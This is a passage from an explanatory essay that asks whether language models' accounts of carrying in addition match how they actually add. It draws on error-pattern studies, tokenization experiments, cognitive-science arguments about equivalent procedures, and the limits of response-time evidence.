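A version that assumes no carry therefore gets about 10% × 50% = 5% of digits wrong. Each wrong digit is 1 too low and is directly to the left of a column whose digits sum to 9 and that receives a carry. The last two digits of the answer are always right, because nothing carries into the ones column. The version that guesses also gets about 5% of digits wrong, but half its errors are too high. For example, it might answer 498 to 256+142, which involves no carries and equals 398.

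Baeumel and colleagues calculate that the guessing version should get the first digit of a three-digit answer right 97.4% of the time. They assume that all 19 possible column sums, from 0 to 18, are equally likely. For random digits, 9 is the most common sum, which lowers the prediction to 95%. This nearly doubles the predicted error rate, from 2.6% to 5%, so a result that closely matches one figure will match the other poorly.

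Accuracy on whole sums is much less informative. Under the version that assumes no carry, a model should get 91% of random three-digit sums and 65% of ten-digit sums right. A model that instead misadded 5% of columns at random would get about 60% of ten-digit sums right. The two kinds of error would be hard to tell apart on a graph of accuracy against length.

The locations of the errors differ far more. Only one carry in ten comes from a column whose digits sum to 9 before any incoming carry is added. All of one-column lookahead's errors should come from such columns, compared with about 10% of the errors of a model that loses carries at random. *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026) uses a wider category, "close carry" errors, which includes lost carries from columns such as 4+6 that one-column lookahead gets right.

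The predicted error rate also rises with the number of numbers being added. With four numbers, the carry into a column can be as large as 3, so a column sum ending in 7, 8 or 9 leaves the next carry uncertain. The last digit of a sum of random digits is equally likely to be any digit, so this happens 30% of the time, and guessing gives the wrong carry in half of those cases. For *k* numbers, up to ten, the predicted error rate is (*k* − 1)/20. It rises by 5 percentage points with each additional number, reaching 15% for four numbers and 45% for ten. Longer lists should also produce more errors under the column method, but there is no reason to expect those errors to increase at this rate or to concentrate on column sums with those endings.

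### "I added the ones first"

A model that writes one digit per token writes the leftmost digit first, so in 402 it writes the 4 before the 0 and the 2. If it had added the ones first, it would have needed to work out the whole carry chain in a single forward pass before writing the 4. It would then have to store the remaining digits or compute them again. One-column lookahead avoids this extra work, which is part of its appeal as a theory, but a model that used it would not be adding the ones first in any sense.

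Some models put several digits in one token. Llama-3-8B, one of the models Baeumel and colleagues studied, can write 402 in a single step, so the order of the digits on the page isn't evidence of the order in which the model calculated them. The calculation could still be sequential within the forward pass, because the layers run one after another, and earlier layers might compute the ones digit before later layers use the carry. But *Understanding Addition In Transformers* (2023) analyzes a small one-layer network and finds that it computes the digits in parallel streams, with different algorithms for the first, middle and last digits. Large models may differ, because a single layer leaves little room for sequential steps.

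One could read "first" more loosely, to mean only that the tens digit depends on the carry, which comes from the ones digits. The report is then hard to get wrong, because the tens digit of any correct answer depends somehow on the ones digits. A useful test needs the literal reading, or at least the claim that the model worked out a carry as a separate step. When the model adds in written reasoning, that claim is easy to check by seeing whether the line for the ones column comes first.

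### Different procedures, identical answers

Some procedures can't be separated by any set of answers, however large. A model could add from right to left but use a faulty rule for carrying, in which it checks whether a column needs to send a carry before adding the carry that column received. In 147+255, the ones digits add to 12, so the model writes 2 and carries 1. The tens digits add to 9, so it sends no carry, then adds the 1 it received and writes 0. The hundreds digits add to 3, and the answer is 302.

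This is also the answer that one-column lookahead gives when it assumes no carry. The two procedures agree on every other sum too, because both send a carry exactly when a column's own digits sum to 10 or more. One works from the right and the other from the left, so "I added the ones first and carried the 1" is a fair description of only the first. If two models, one using each procedure, both described their work this way, their answers could not show which model was telling the truth.

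Psychologists faced the general form of this problem when they disagreed about mental images. Some thought people store an image as something like a picture, and others as a set of abstract statements. Anderson (1978), in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, showed that each kind of theory can reproduce the other's predictions. Suppose every internal state in the first theory corresponds to exactly one state in the second. The second theory can then include a process that translates its state into the first theory's terms, applies the first theory's operation and translates the result back. This process will give the same response to every stimulus, and will take the same time at every step if the translations and operations can run fast enough.

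In Anderson's example, people judge whether a tilted letter is normal or mirror-reversed. According to one theory, they mentally turn a grid of dots in small steps until the letter is upright. According to the other, they store the letter as a list of lines and angles and change one number, its orientation, in equally small steps. Both theories predict that people take longer when the tilt is larger. Anderson concluded that behavior alone can't settle whether the representation is pictorial, though decisive evidence from physiology could.

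In *Distinguishing theories of representation* (1978), the psychologist Frederick Hayes-Roth argued that Anderson's theorem doesn't support that conclusion. One fallacy he identified in the argument was the idea that a theory deserves equal credit for accommodating data that supported its rival. He seems right as a point about evidence, since the result could have refuted a theory that predicted it in advance, but not one fitted to it afterward. Anderson accepted that predictive success is evidence, but only for a representation together with the processes that operate on it.

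For self-reports about addition, much of this indeterminacy is harmless. Suppose a model stores every digit as 9 minus that digit, so that 36 becomes 63 and 59 becomes 40, and its addition table uses the same code. It could still add in columns and carry as usual. Its answers would not reveal the code, but "I added the ones and carried the 1" would still be a reasonable description. The faulty right-to-left procedure is a more serious case because a model could give the same answers using a different procedure, which the same report would misdescribe.

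Anderson also pointed out that a theory with equivalents can still be proved wrong, and that disproving it disproves its equivalents too. If a model's errors occur throughout the answer, they count against both one-column lookahead and the faulty right-to-left procedure. A researcher can therefore rule out whole groups of procedures without being able to choose within a group.

### Steps in sequence or in parallel

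The column method is serial: it finishes one column before starting the next. Two-path addition does two things at once. An increase in time with the number of columns doesn't show whether a process is serial or parallel, as Townsend (1990) explains in *Serial vs. Parallel Processing*. Suppose a serial adder takes 100 milliseconds per column, so four columns take 400. A parallel adder with limited capacity might start all four at once, each at a quarter of the speed, and also finish in 400 milliseconds. The two adders' times would match for any number of columns.

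A time that stays flat as the number of columns grows is more informative than one that rises, because it makes an ordinary serial process hard to defend. Townsend calls this difference an "asymmetry in strength of inference" and complains that researchers kept overlooking it.

Better experiments can distinguish many serial processes from parallel ones. One method is to make two parts of a task harder, separately and then together. Suppose each of two columns normally takes 300 milliseconds, and harder digits add 100 to whichever column they are in. A serial adder needs 600 milliseconds in the easy version, 700 with one hard column and 800 with two. A parallel adder that waits for both columns needs 300, 400 and 400, because the two delays overlap. The method assumes that each change affects only its own column, and carrying could easily violate that assumption. Townsend recommends combining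 several methods, since each rests on assumptions that could be wrong.

Two decades later, Townsend, Yang and Burns (2011), in *Experimental Discrimination of the World's Simplest and Most Antipodal Models*, still found serial and parallel models "shockingly hard to tell apart". They list three other properties that researchers have often confused with the serial–parallel difference: when the process stops, whether its parts influence each other, and how its capacity changes with load. Language models complicate the problem further, because every forward pass is both serial and parallel. The layers run in sequence, and within each layer many computations run side by side.

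### What counts as the same algorithm

Whether a report is accurate also depends on how closely the model's procedure has to resemble the one reported. In the chapter *Constraining Functional Architecture*, the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn (1984) distinguishes weak from strong equivalence. Two systems are weakly equivalent if they give the same output for every input, and strongly equivalent if they also use the same algorithm, built from the same basic operations.

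Pylyshyn proposes an intermediate test, which he calls complexity equivalence. Two procedures pass if their use of resources, such as steps or memory, varies in the same way as the input changes. Their totals can differ, since one machine may be faster. A constant-time table lookup is a different algorithm from a search that slows down as the table grows. For addition, the test would be whether resource use varies with columns, carries and carry chains as the column method requires. Pylyshyn considers complexity equivalence necessary but not sufficient for strong equivalence.

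He also argues that behavior can establish more than weak equivalence. Every science has only observations to go on, he says, but researchers treat different kinds of observation differently. The theory has to produce the system's answers. Response times are also evidence about how the system produced those answers, but only if there is independent reason to think that more steps take more time. He treats verbal reports as evidence too, but warns that people may miss steps or rationalize afterward.

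*Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm* is more skeptical. It argues that neither processing times nor verbal reports can decide between computational theories unless the states in those theories correspond to types of brain state. That condition is hard to meet in psychology but more practical for language models, whose internal states researchers can record. Recording them doesn't settle how models add, though. Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three other models and proposed that they represent numbers on a helix, a kind of spiral, and add by manipulating it. This procedure differs from two-path addition, but either could give 95.

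Pylyshyn's distinction also applies to written reasoning. Any system flexible enough to follow instructions can imitate a procedure that isn't built into it, as a person does when working through a computer program by hand. A model that writes out columns carries out the column method in its text, but the steps it treats as basic, such as 6+9 = 15, still happen inside the network by whatever means it has. The statement "I added 6 and 9, then carried the 1" can therefore be true of the written procedure without explaining how the model added 6 and 9.

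### How much a result should change one's mind

Because rival procedures share many predictions, a failed prediction is usually stronger evidence than a successful one. The likelihood ratio measures this strength. It is the probability of a result if the hypothesis is true, divided by the probability of the same result if the hypothesis is false. Multiplying the odds on the hypothesis before the test by this ratio gives the odds afterward.

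Suppose a model reports that it used the column method, and a researcher thinks the report is as likely to be true as false. The researcher predicts more errors on sums with a carry than on matched sums without one. To use invented figures, say the probability of finding this pattern is 90% if the model uses the column method and 60% if it uses something else, since a crude estimate or a memorized table with gaps could also produce it. Finding the pattern gives a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.6 = 1.5, which raises the probability that the report is true from 50% to 60%. Not finding it gives a ratio of 0.1/0.4 = 0.25, which lowers the probability from 50% to 20%.

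The imbalance arises because the hypotheses' predictions overlap. If the rivals had only a 5% chance of producing the pattern, finding it would give a ratio of 18 and raise the probability to 95%. Failing to find it would lower the probability to about 10%, a slightly smaller change. Researchers who want a successful prediction to provide strong evidence should therefore look for patterns that the rivals rarely produce.

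Failing to find the pattern is also weak evidence against the report if the test was unlikely to detect it. With few errors to analyze, the probability of finding the pattern might be 50% if the model uses the column method and 40% otherwise. A failure then gives a likelihood ratio of 0.5/0.6, or about 0.83, which lowers the probability that the report is true from 50% to only about 45%.

Error locations can provide much stronger evidence than this. Suppose that one-column lookahead makes 90% of its errors in the places where it should fail, while a model that loses carries at random makes only 10% of its errors there. Each error in one of those places then favors lookahead by 9 to 1, and each error elsewhere counts against it by the same factor. If the errors are independent, three in the predicted places favor lookahead by 729 to 1, enough to turn prior odds of 100 to 1 against it into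 odds of about 7 to 1 in its favor. But this compares lookahead only with random carry loss. The faulty right-to-left adder predicts errors in the same places as lookahead, so the three errors support it equally.

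## Errors by digit length and carries

In February 2026, Bie and colleagues at Google published a study of addition mistakes in seven commercial systems. They asked each system to add two random numbers of equal length, from 1 to 100 digits, and to write only the answer. Each system was given 100 pairs at every length. The systems were Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5, and Google's Gemma 3 27B, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and Gemini 2.5 Pro with and without the ability to run code. The researchers marked leniently, counting a response with several numbers as correct if any of them was the right sum.

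Accuracy dropped well below 100% as the numbers grew for every system except the one that could run code. Most systems were already making errors at 20 digits. The system that could run code usually calculated the sum with a short Python script, and it made errors when it didn't use the script or miscopied the result.

The test may not have been strictly answer-only for every model. GPT-5 and the Gemini 2.5 models are reasoning models, which can write hidden working before the visible answer, and Bie and colleagues don't mention switching this off. If GPT-5 wrote out columns first, its errors come from written addition, and a later report of carrying could accurately describe that hidden text. GPT-4o and Gemma 3 are not reasoning models, so their errors are better evidence about addition inside the network.

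### Shifted numbers and borderline carries

Most of the mistakes were of two kinds. In a misalignment error, the model adds the numbers as if one of them were shifted left or right. The correct answer to 555,555 + 123,456 is 679,011, but a model that shifts the first number one place to the left adds 5,555,550 and 123,456 and gets 5,679,006. Bie and colleagues counted an answer as misaligned if at least its first six digits matched the sum with one number shifted by up to ten places in either direction. With twenty possible shifts and about a million possible six-digit openings, a random answer would pass this test about 0.002% of the time.

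A close-carry error is a wrong decision about a borderline carry. To find one, the researchers took the first wrong digit from the left and totaled the column immediately to its right, including any carry into that column. If the total was 10 and the wrong digit was 1 too small, the model had missed a carry. If the total was 9 and the digit was 1 too large, the model had added an unneeded carry. For 11+19=30, any answer in the twenties counts as a close-carry error.

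| Model | Errors that were misaligned or close carries | Digits per token | Most common shift in misaligned sums |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.4% | 1 | 1 place |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 87.9% | Up to 3 | 3 places |
| GPT-4o | 77.5% | Up to 3 | 3 places |
| GPT-5 | 62.9% | Up to 3 | Less consistent in direction |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.4% | 1 | 1 place |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.6% | 1 | 1 place |

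The percentages combine both kinds of error, so a high figure doesn't necessarily mean a model had trouble with carrying. Close carries made up most of Claude Opus 4.1's mistakes, while misalignment made up most of Gemini 2.5 Pro's and GPT-5's. Some models also produced "runaway" answers, which were at least 50% longer than the correct sum and sometimes thousands of digits long.

The close-carry errors show that the models weren't forgetting carries at random. With random digits, a column total of 11 is nearly as common as a total of 10 (8.5% of columns against 9.5%), and both require a carry. A model that forgot carries at random would miss them about equally often after either total. Bie and colleagues found that missed carries after a total of 10, and false carries after a total of 9, were much more frequent than any other combination of total and error.

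### Why long sums fail more often

Bie and colleagues suggest a simple explanation for part of the decline with length. Suppose a model makes errors only at close carries, independently and with probability *p* at each one. The probability of a correct answer is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ, where *n* is the number of close carries. The same formula applies to independent slips in the column method, except that *n* there is the number of columns.

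About one column in five involves a close carry, so a 20-digit sum has about 4 of them and a 75-digit sum about 15. If *p*, the chance of an error at each close carry, is 2%, the model gets 0.98⁴ = 92% of the shorter sums right and 0.98¹⁵ = 74% of the longer ones, which are harder only because they have more close carries.

Many explanations predict falling accuracy, so the researchers also checked where the first slip occurred. They selected sums with exactly 15 close carries and excluded answers that were wrong in other ways. If slips are independent and each close carry has probability *p* of causing one, a model should get *i* close carries right before its first mistake with probability *p*(1 − *p*)ⁱ. When *p* is 2%, the first mistake should come at the first close carry on 2% of sums and at the fifteenth on 1.5%. The models' mistakes often followed this pattern closely, especially Gemma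 3 27B's. Several other models slipped less often than predicted at the last close carry, which fits their generally better accuracy on the final digits.

Independent errors don't show which method a model uses, though. The formula would fit a model that uses the column method and misjudges each borderline carry independently, but it would also fit one that uses one-column lookahead and guesses independently each time.

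### Later models

The systems in this study date from 2024 and 2025, and no published study appears to have repeated the test on the stronger ones their makers have since released. *LLM Mental Math*, an informal check of multiplication updated in June 2026, found that GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 answered all 35 trials correctly, on seven problems, the hardest being 987,654,321 × 123,456,789. If the models wrote hidden working first, their scores measure written calculation and give little evidence of what they can do in a single forward pass.

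Small models still make mistakes, but the error pattern found for addition may not extend to other arithmetic. *Close enough?* (2026) tested two small Qwen3.5 models on multiplication and did not find the off-by-one errors typical of addition. Multiplying two-digit numbers can produce carries as large as 17, whereas adding two numbers never produces a carry above 1. The shares in the table above are therefore best read as describing addition in models from 2024 and 2025.

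### Length in digits and length in tokens

GPT-5's accuracy was significantly higher when the number of digits was a multiple of three, particularly for long numbers, rather than falling smoothly as the numbers grew. If difficulty depended on the number of columns, 15-digit sums should be harder than 14-digit ones, and no way of counting steps in the column method would predict that every third length is easier.

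The likely cause is tokenization. GPT-5's tokenizer splits a number into groups of three digits from the left, so a 15-digit number becomes five equal groups, while a 14-digit number ends with a group of two. Bie and colleagues found the same three-digit pattern in the misalignment errors of GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1, but not in those of the Gemini and Gemma models, which tokenize each digit separately. They inferred Claude's grouping by sending numbers of different lengths to Anthropic's token-counting service, where the count rose by one for every three digits. The models with single-digit tokens tended to misalign more often overall, so larger tokens are not necessarily worse.

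Singh and Strouse (2024) showed in *Tokenization counts* that the grouping of digits can strongly affect addition. They asked the March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to add two numbers of seven to nine digits each, after showing them up to eight solved examples. Both models split numbers into threes from the left, so 8302080 became 830, 208 and 0. Writing 8,302,080 instead forces the groups 8, 302 and 080, which line up by place value. With eight examples, adding commas raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.6% to 97.8% and GPT-4's from 84.4% to 98.9%.

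Spaces, periods, dollar signs and number signs in the same positions worked about as well as commas, so the comma itself wasn't responsible. Separators that kept the original left-to-right grouping didn't restore the accuracy, and neither did extra spaces around the plus and equals signs, so the extra computation that comes with extra tokens wasn't responsible either.

In a larger set of 1,300 problems without commas, GPT-3.5 got about 94% right when the answer had as many digits as the longer of the two numbers, but only 8.25% right when a final carry made the answer one digit longer. The extra digit also shifts how the digits are grouped into tokens, so a researcher studying carries could easily have mistaken these errors for a failure to carry. In 8302080 + 3529456 = 11831536, for example, the first token of each number covers the millions down to the ten thousands, while the first token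 of the answer covers the ten millions down to the hundred thousands. With commas, the groups line up again, and GPT-3.5 made only 25 errors on all 1,300 problems, including those with longer answers.

When the answer was longer and GPT-3.5 got it wrong, the first three digits were always right and the fourth, which begins the answer's second token, was always wrong. The fourth digit was off by 1 slightly more often than by other amounts, but the error sizes were spread fairly evenly, so a lost carry explains few of the errors. Apart from these cases, accuracy showed no trend with the number of carries.

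Of the remaining errors, 24 out of 25 with commas and 53 out of 56 without them were off by one. Nearly all were in the last digit of a token, which is the digit that receives a carry from the next token. These look much more like carrying errors, and they suggest that GPT-3.5 handled carries well inside a three-digit group but had more trouble passing them between groups. If it added in columns at all, each column may have been three digits wide.

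GPT-3.5 could also add the commas itself. When the examples led it to repeat the sum with commas before answering, it did nearly as well as when the problem already had them. Using commas only in the answer helped much less. The later models that Singh and Strouse tested showed the same effect, though it was weaker in the June 2023 version of GPT-4 and stronger again in GPT-4 Turbo.

Adding commas to numbers changes the text as well as the grouping of digits. In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) avoided this by giving Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the same digits and changing only how the tokenizer divided them. On 1,000 additions and subtractions of ten-digit numbers, grouping in threes from the right instead of the left raised accuracy from 36.5% to 70.2%. The number of columns and carries stayed the same, so the difference came entirely from tokenization.

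Separators can also lower accuracy. When Dalton put a vertical bar between all the digits of each number, the fully trained Olmo model's accuracy was 56.3%, compared with 85.9% for ordinary formatting. The two conditions used different sums, so part of the gap may be chance. But researchers who add separators to control how numbers are split into tokens should check how the separators themselves affect accuracy.

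### Looking one column ahead

Baeumel and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read the digits of a three-digit answer from a model's internal activity just before it wrote the hundreds digit. For Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, which write one digit at a time, the probes read the hundreds digit accurately and the tens digit less well. They got the ones digit right less than 24% of the time, where guessing would give 10%. From these results, the researchers proposed that the two models use one-column lookahead, which means checking the next column for a carry and ignoring everything beyond it, and they then tested this proposal.

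This hypothesis predicts which sums should be difficult. The team wrote 100 sums for each of five arrangements of carries and recorded how often each model got the hundreds digit right:

| Arrangement | Example | Is one column enough? | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No carry | 231+124=355 | Yes | 100% | 100% | 98% |
| Carry from the ones stops at the tens | 236+125=361 | Yes | 100% | 99% | 96% |
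| Carry from the tens | 252+163=415 | Yes | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| Carry from the ones passes through the tens | 246+155=401 | No | 77% | 94% | 68% |
| No carry, but the tens digits sum to 9 | 256+142=398 | No | 71% | 80% | 75% |

The models had trouble with exactly the two arrangements where, under the hypothesis, one column isn't enough. The last row is especially informative because those sums contain no carries, so they should have been easy if carries were the source of the difficulty.

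The results also show that the strict version of the hypothesis is wrong. A model that uses only the hundreds and tens columns can't distinguish the last two rows, because the tens digits sum to 9 in both. If it predicts a carry 70% of the time, it will get about 70% of one group right and 30% of the other. The two accuracies should add up to about 100% however often it predicts a carry, but they add up to 148% for Mistral-7B, 174% for Gemma-2-9B and 143% for Gemma-2-2B. With 100 sums in each group, these differences from 100% are far too large to be chance. Baeumel and colleagues suggest that Gemma-2-9B does well on the 246+155 group because it tends to write the carry when unsure. But that tendency would have lowered its accuracy on the 256+142 group, where it still got 80% right. All three models must have been using some information from the ones column.

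Overall accuracy shows a similar pattern. The predicted accuracy for the first digit was 97.4% by the researchers' calculation and about 95% for random digits. In tests without a solved example, Mistral-7B reached 94.0%, Gemma-2-2B 92.2% and Gemma-2-9B 98.8%. Gemma-2-9B exceeded both predictions, but its errors were still mostly on the predicted sums, those whose tens digits add up to 9. These make up 10% of random sums, and at the model's accuracy on them, they alone would produce an error rate of about 1.3%, close to the 1.2% observed.

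The hypothesis also predicts lower accuracy on longer lists of numbers. Baeumel and colleagues calculate that first-digit accuracy should be 92.8% with three numbers, 87.8% with four and 55.5% with ten, slightly above the figures for random digits. They tested lists of up to eleven three-digit numbers, with 5,000 problems per length. The accuracy of Mistral and the Gemma models followed the predicted decline closely, but fell below it for the longest lists. The researchers suspect that the models had seen few such lists in training. The match in shape is good evidence for some kind of short lookahead, although a model that was simply worse at longer lists might show a similar curve.

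Llama-3-8B, which can write a three-digit answer as a single token, got at least 99% right in every row of the table. The team therefore gave it six-digit sums, which it writes as two tokens. Its accuracy on the thousands digit dropped sharply when a carry started in the tens and passed through the hundreds, as in 111,382 + 111,634. The thousands digit is the last digit of the first token, which is also where Singh and Strouse found most of GPT-3.5's off-by-one errors.

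The evidence from the larger Llama-3-70B is weaker than the researchers suggest. The model got the thousands digit right on only 48% of sums where the carry passed through the hundreds, which fits the hypothesis. But it was right on only 67% of sums where the carry came directly from the hundreds, which should be easy, and 79% of sums with no carry. Since it got about a fifth of the no-carry sums wrong, the model clearly has some other problem as well.

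### From behavior to a circuit

The first version of the paper, from February 2025, contained the probes and the error patterns but no account of the mechanism. The November 2025 version added one. Earlier work had identified groups of neurons in Gemma-2-9B associated with particular digits of the answer. It found a large group for the hundreds and a smaller one for the tens, but none for the ones.

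Baeumel and colleagues tested whether the tens group transmits a carry to the hundreds. While the model worked on 347+231=578, which has no carry, they replaced the activity of the tens group with its activity from 347+482=829, which has one. If the group transmits the carry, the model should start its answer with 6 instead of 5. Across 200 such interventions, the probability of the original digit fell by 49.6 percentage points and that of the next higher digit rose by 48.8.

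This is the clearest case so far in which researchers made a behavioral prediction about addition, tested it on a model's errors and later found supporting evidence inside the network. The hypothesis started from the probes, however, so the success is not purely behavioral. The circuit also confirms only part of the hypothesis, because the experiment shows that information about the tens column affects the hundreds digit but does not show that information from the ones column is absent. Gemma-2-9B is also the model whose answers give the clearest evidence that it uses the ones column.

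### A graded sense of the carry

A different procedure could explain why the models do better than guessing but still fail when a column's sum is near 9. *The Shape of Addition* (Wen, Zhu et al., 2026) proposes that a model estimates how close the digits to the right come to producing a carry. It adds a tenth of the next column's sum, a hundredth of the sum after that, and so on. In 147+255, the tens digits sum to 9 and the ones digits to 12, which gives 0.9 + 0.12 = 1.02 for the hundreds. The true carry is this total rounded down, which is 1. For 256+142, the total is 0.98 and the carry is 0. A slightly noisy estimate will often fall on the wrong side of 1 in both cases.

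Wen and colleagues tested this on 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers in Qwen3-4B. Errors were common when the total was close to a whole number and rare when it was about halfway between two. The best fit had random noise with a standard deviation of about 0.05. Applying the same noise to Baeumel's two hard arrangements, with random digits, gives predicted accuracies of about 68% and 76%. Gemma-2-2B scored 68% and 75%. The agreement is partly luck, since the noise level comes from a different model and harder sums, but it shows that a graded estimate can produce such results without guessing.

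The two theories make different predictions for sums such as 341+162=503. The tens digits add up to exactly 10, so a model that looks one column ahead should have no difficulty, but the graded total is 1.03, so a model with a noisy estimate should often miss the carry. Close-carry errors as Bie and colleagues define them can't distinguish the theories, because the category mixes columns whose digits sum to 9 before any incoming carry (about 53% of the category, with random digits) with columns whose digits don't. Sorting the same answers by the digits' sum without the incoming carry would be a much better test.

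### Did the model carry?

None of these studies asked the models how they had added. Their results bear on the method that models usually describe, but they can't show whether any particular self-report was true.

A single wrong answer can be misleading about how a model adds. Baeumel and colleagues noticed that when a model wrongly starts the answer to 246+155 with a 3, it often continues with 91. The resulting 391 is closer to the correct 401 than the 301 that lookahead alone would produce. A person adding in columns would also get 391 if they forgot to carry the 1 from the ones column. But the model seems to have gotten the first digit wrong and then adjusted the remaining digits, rather than forgotten a carry.

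Someone who sometimes forgets to carry from the ones column should do so about as often in 246+155 as in 236+125. Mistral-7B got the hundreds digit wrong in 23% of sums like 246+155 but made no errors on sums like 236+125. It also failed on 29% of sums like 256+142, which require no carrying. So its errors don't fit a column method in which the model occasionally forgets a carry.

Mistral's results also count against a version of the column method in which the model works from the right but misjudges totals close to 10. That version would explain both of the difficult arrangements, since the tens total is 10 in 246+155 and 9 in 256+142. But the model should then also make mistakes when the tens reach 9 or 10 in other ways, as in 246+145, where a carry from the ones brings them to 9, and 252+153, where the tens digits alone add up to 10. If the researchers drew the digits at random, a fifth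 of the sums in each of the two easier carry groups have such a total. At Mistral's error rate, that would mean about ten mistakes across the two groups, and it made none. Wen's graded estimate would predict about five, so this result counts against it too, though less strongly.

For Mistral-7B, "I added the ones, then carried the 1" is probably a false account of how it adds when it answers without showing its working. The evidence against this account is weaker for Gemma-2-9B, which made too few errors to separate the possibilities, and weaker still for the systems in Bie's study. Claude Opus 4.1's close-carry errors fit a column method with unreliable decisions near 10, a graded estimate, or a short lookahead combined with some other source of error. These errors are evidence against the model forgetting carries at random, but an explanation like "I carried the 1" doesn't usually include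 how reliably the model carries.

### Separating length, carries, chains and tokens

In a random sample of sums, longer numbers have more carries, longer carry chains and more tokens, so a proper test has to vary these separately. The following sums show how to do this for a model that splits six-digit numbers into two groups of three. Chain length is the number of adjacent columns that send a carry.

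| Sum | Carries | Longest chain | Carries between tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 222222+333333=555555 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 272727+353535=626262 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 222447+333555=556002 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 222247+333355=555602 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 224722+335533=560255 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

All the answers have six digits, so a longer answer can't shift the grouping. The second and third sums have the same number of carries but different chain lengths. The last two contain the same six pairs of digits in a different order, which moves the chain across the boundary between the tokens. If a model does worse on the last sum and others like it, neither the number of steps nor the difficulty of any column can explain the difference.

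Researchers have already used parts of this design. *The Confidence Shortcut* (2026) kept numbers at 32 digits and varied the longest run of columns that sum to 9, with 500 sums for each minimum length. *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs* (2026) wrote numbers below 100 with a leading zero, as in 036+059, which makes them longer without adding carries. Both studies used specially trained models, so their results may not apply to commercial ones, but the methods would. Some of Dalton's sums had digits that suggest a carry chain where none exists. These decoys are worth copying, particularly since long carry chains were the easiest class in that study.

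Token boundaries are the hardest of the four to control from outside. With an open model, a researcher can regroup the digits directly, as Zheng and colleagues did. With a commercial model, a researcher can choose lengths that are multiples of three, move the carry chain as in the table, or add separators and include a control with the same separators in unhelpful places.

The sample also has to be large enough to contain errors. With 500 sums of each type and an error rate of 5%, there will be about 25 errors per type, and the measured rate will typically be within a percentage point or so of the true one. Hidden reasoning needs to be off, and the researcher should ask for the self-report only after the model has answered. The researcher can then compare errors on sums where the self-report describes carrying with errors on sums where it describes another method.

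## Response time and token probabilities

Capable models make few mistakes on short sums, so a researcher who studies only errors may have little to analyze. Psychologists also used response times, which yield data on every trial, including correct ones. Response times are useful in people because extra mental steps usually take extra time, but extra steps don't take extra time in most language models.

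### The same layers for 2+2 and 67+58

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which normally apply a fixed number of layers to every token, as *Adaptive Computation Depth via Learned Token Routing in Transformers* (2026) explains. A model with 80 layers runs all 80 to write the 4 after "2+2=", and all 80 again to write the first token after "67+58=". If it carries a 1 in the second sum, it does so within those 80 layers, which adds no time.

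The second sum may still take longer, because some models output 125 as three tokens, each of which needs a forward pass. But those models also need three passes for 111+14, which has the same answer and no carries.

Townsend regarded a flat response time as strong evidence against an ordinary serial process. That inference works for people but not for a standard transformer, whose time per token is flat whatever procedure its layers carry out, so the likelihood ratio is 1. If a model reports carrying and its sums with carries take no longer than the others, the timing is no evidence against the report.

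### What the clock measures

Someone using a commercial model can time only the delay between sending a question and receiving the answer. Several things change that delay:

- Server load. Requests wait in a queue when the service is busy, and the network adds a delay of its own.
- Batching. Servers process many users' requests together. Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *Depth-adaptive Inference of Looped Language Models via Continuous Depth Batching*, explain that loading a model's weights from memory often takes much longer than the calculation, so it pays to use each load for many requests. In the two models they measured, a step took nearly the same time for any small batch, but for large batches the time grew roughly in proportion to the batch. The same sum can therefore take longer because more people are using the model.
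- Text length. A longer prompt takes longer to read, and a longer answer takes longer to write. Writing the output takes up most of the time, according to *Time Will Tell* (2024).
- Caching. A server can keep its work on earlier text and reuse it. A researcher who repeats the same instructions might see later trials speed up, which would look like an effect of practice.
- Speculative decoding. A small, fast model drafts several tokens, and the large model checks them all at once.

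Speculative decoding is the most misleading of these, because it can make response time depend on difficulty. Carlini and Nasr (2024), in *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference*, explain that a large model can check a run of drafted tokens much faster than it can generate them one by one. It keeps the draft up to the first token it rejects, and drafting restarts from there.

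Without drafting, a large model that writes one digit per token needs six passes in a row to answer 224722+335533=560255. If the small model drafts all six digits correctly, the large model can confirm them in one pass, but if the small model misses a carry, the large model rejects part of the draft and needs at least one more round. A user would see longer delays on sums with carries, as the column method predicts, but the delays would come from the small model's trouble with carrying, not from the large model's procedure.

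Carlini and Nasr found timing differences of this kind in a commercial service. They measured how long versions of GPT-4 took to return their first 100 tokens. The June 2023 version was equally fast on easy requests, such as counting to 100, and hard ones, such as writing a program to test for prime numbers. The April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo was twice as fast on the easy requests as on the hard ones. Output length can't explain the gap, since every measurement covered 100 tokens, but the researchers did not determine which technique caused it. *Speedbumps* (2026) still describes speculative decoding as a source of observable timing differences. Providers change how they run a model, so times from different weeks may not be comparable.

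### Designs that vary the work per token

Some models spend more computation on some tokens than on others. With early exit, a model stops partway through its layers once it is ready to predict the next token. Looped models run the same block of layers several times and can use fewer loops for some tokens. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) introduced one such family, Ouro. The *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025) describes a model that varies how many specialized sub-networks process each token.

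In principle, the number of loops a model uses could serve as a step count. *Understanding Dynamic Compute Allocation in Recurrent Transformers* (Moosa, Lohit and colleagues, 2026) reports on small looped models trained on arithmetic expressions with 3 to 16 operations. Without any instruction about difficulty, the models learned to use more loops on longer expressions. One version did some of the extra work while still reading the expression, so timing only the answer would have missed it.

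The pattern did not carry over to ordinary language. Moosa and colleagues added the same mechanism to a Llama model and gave it school word problems at three levels of difficulty. Accuracy fell from 46% to 24% to 6%, while the average depth stayed at about 6 loops. Even an outsider who could see the exact depth could not have used it to tell which problems were hard for the model.

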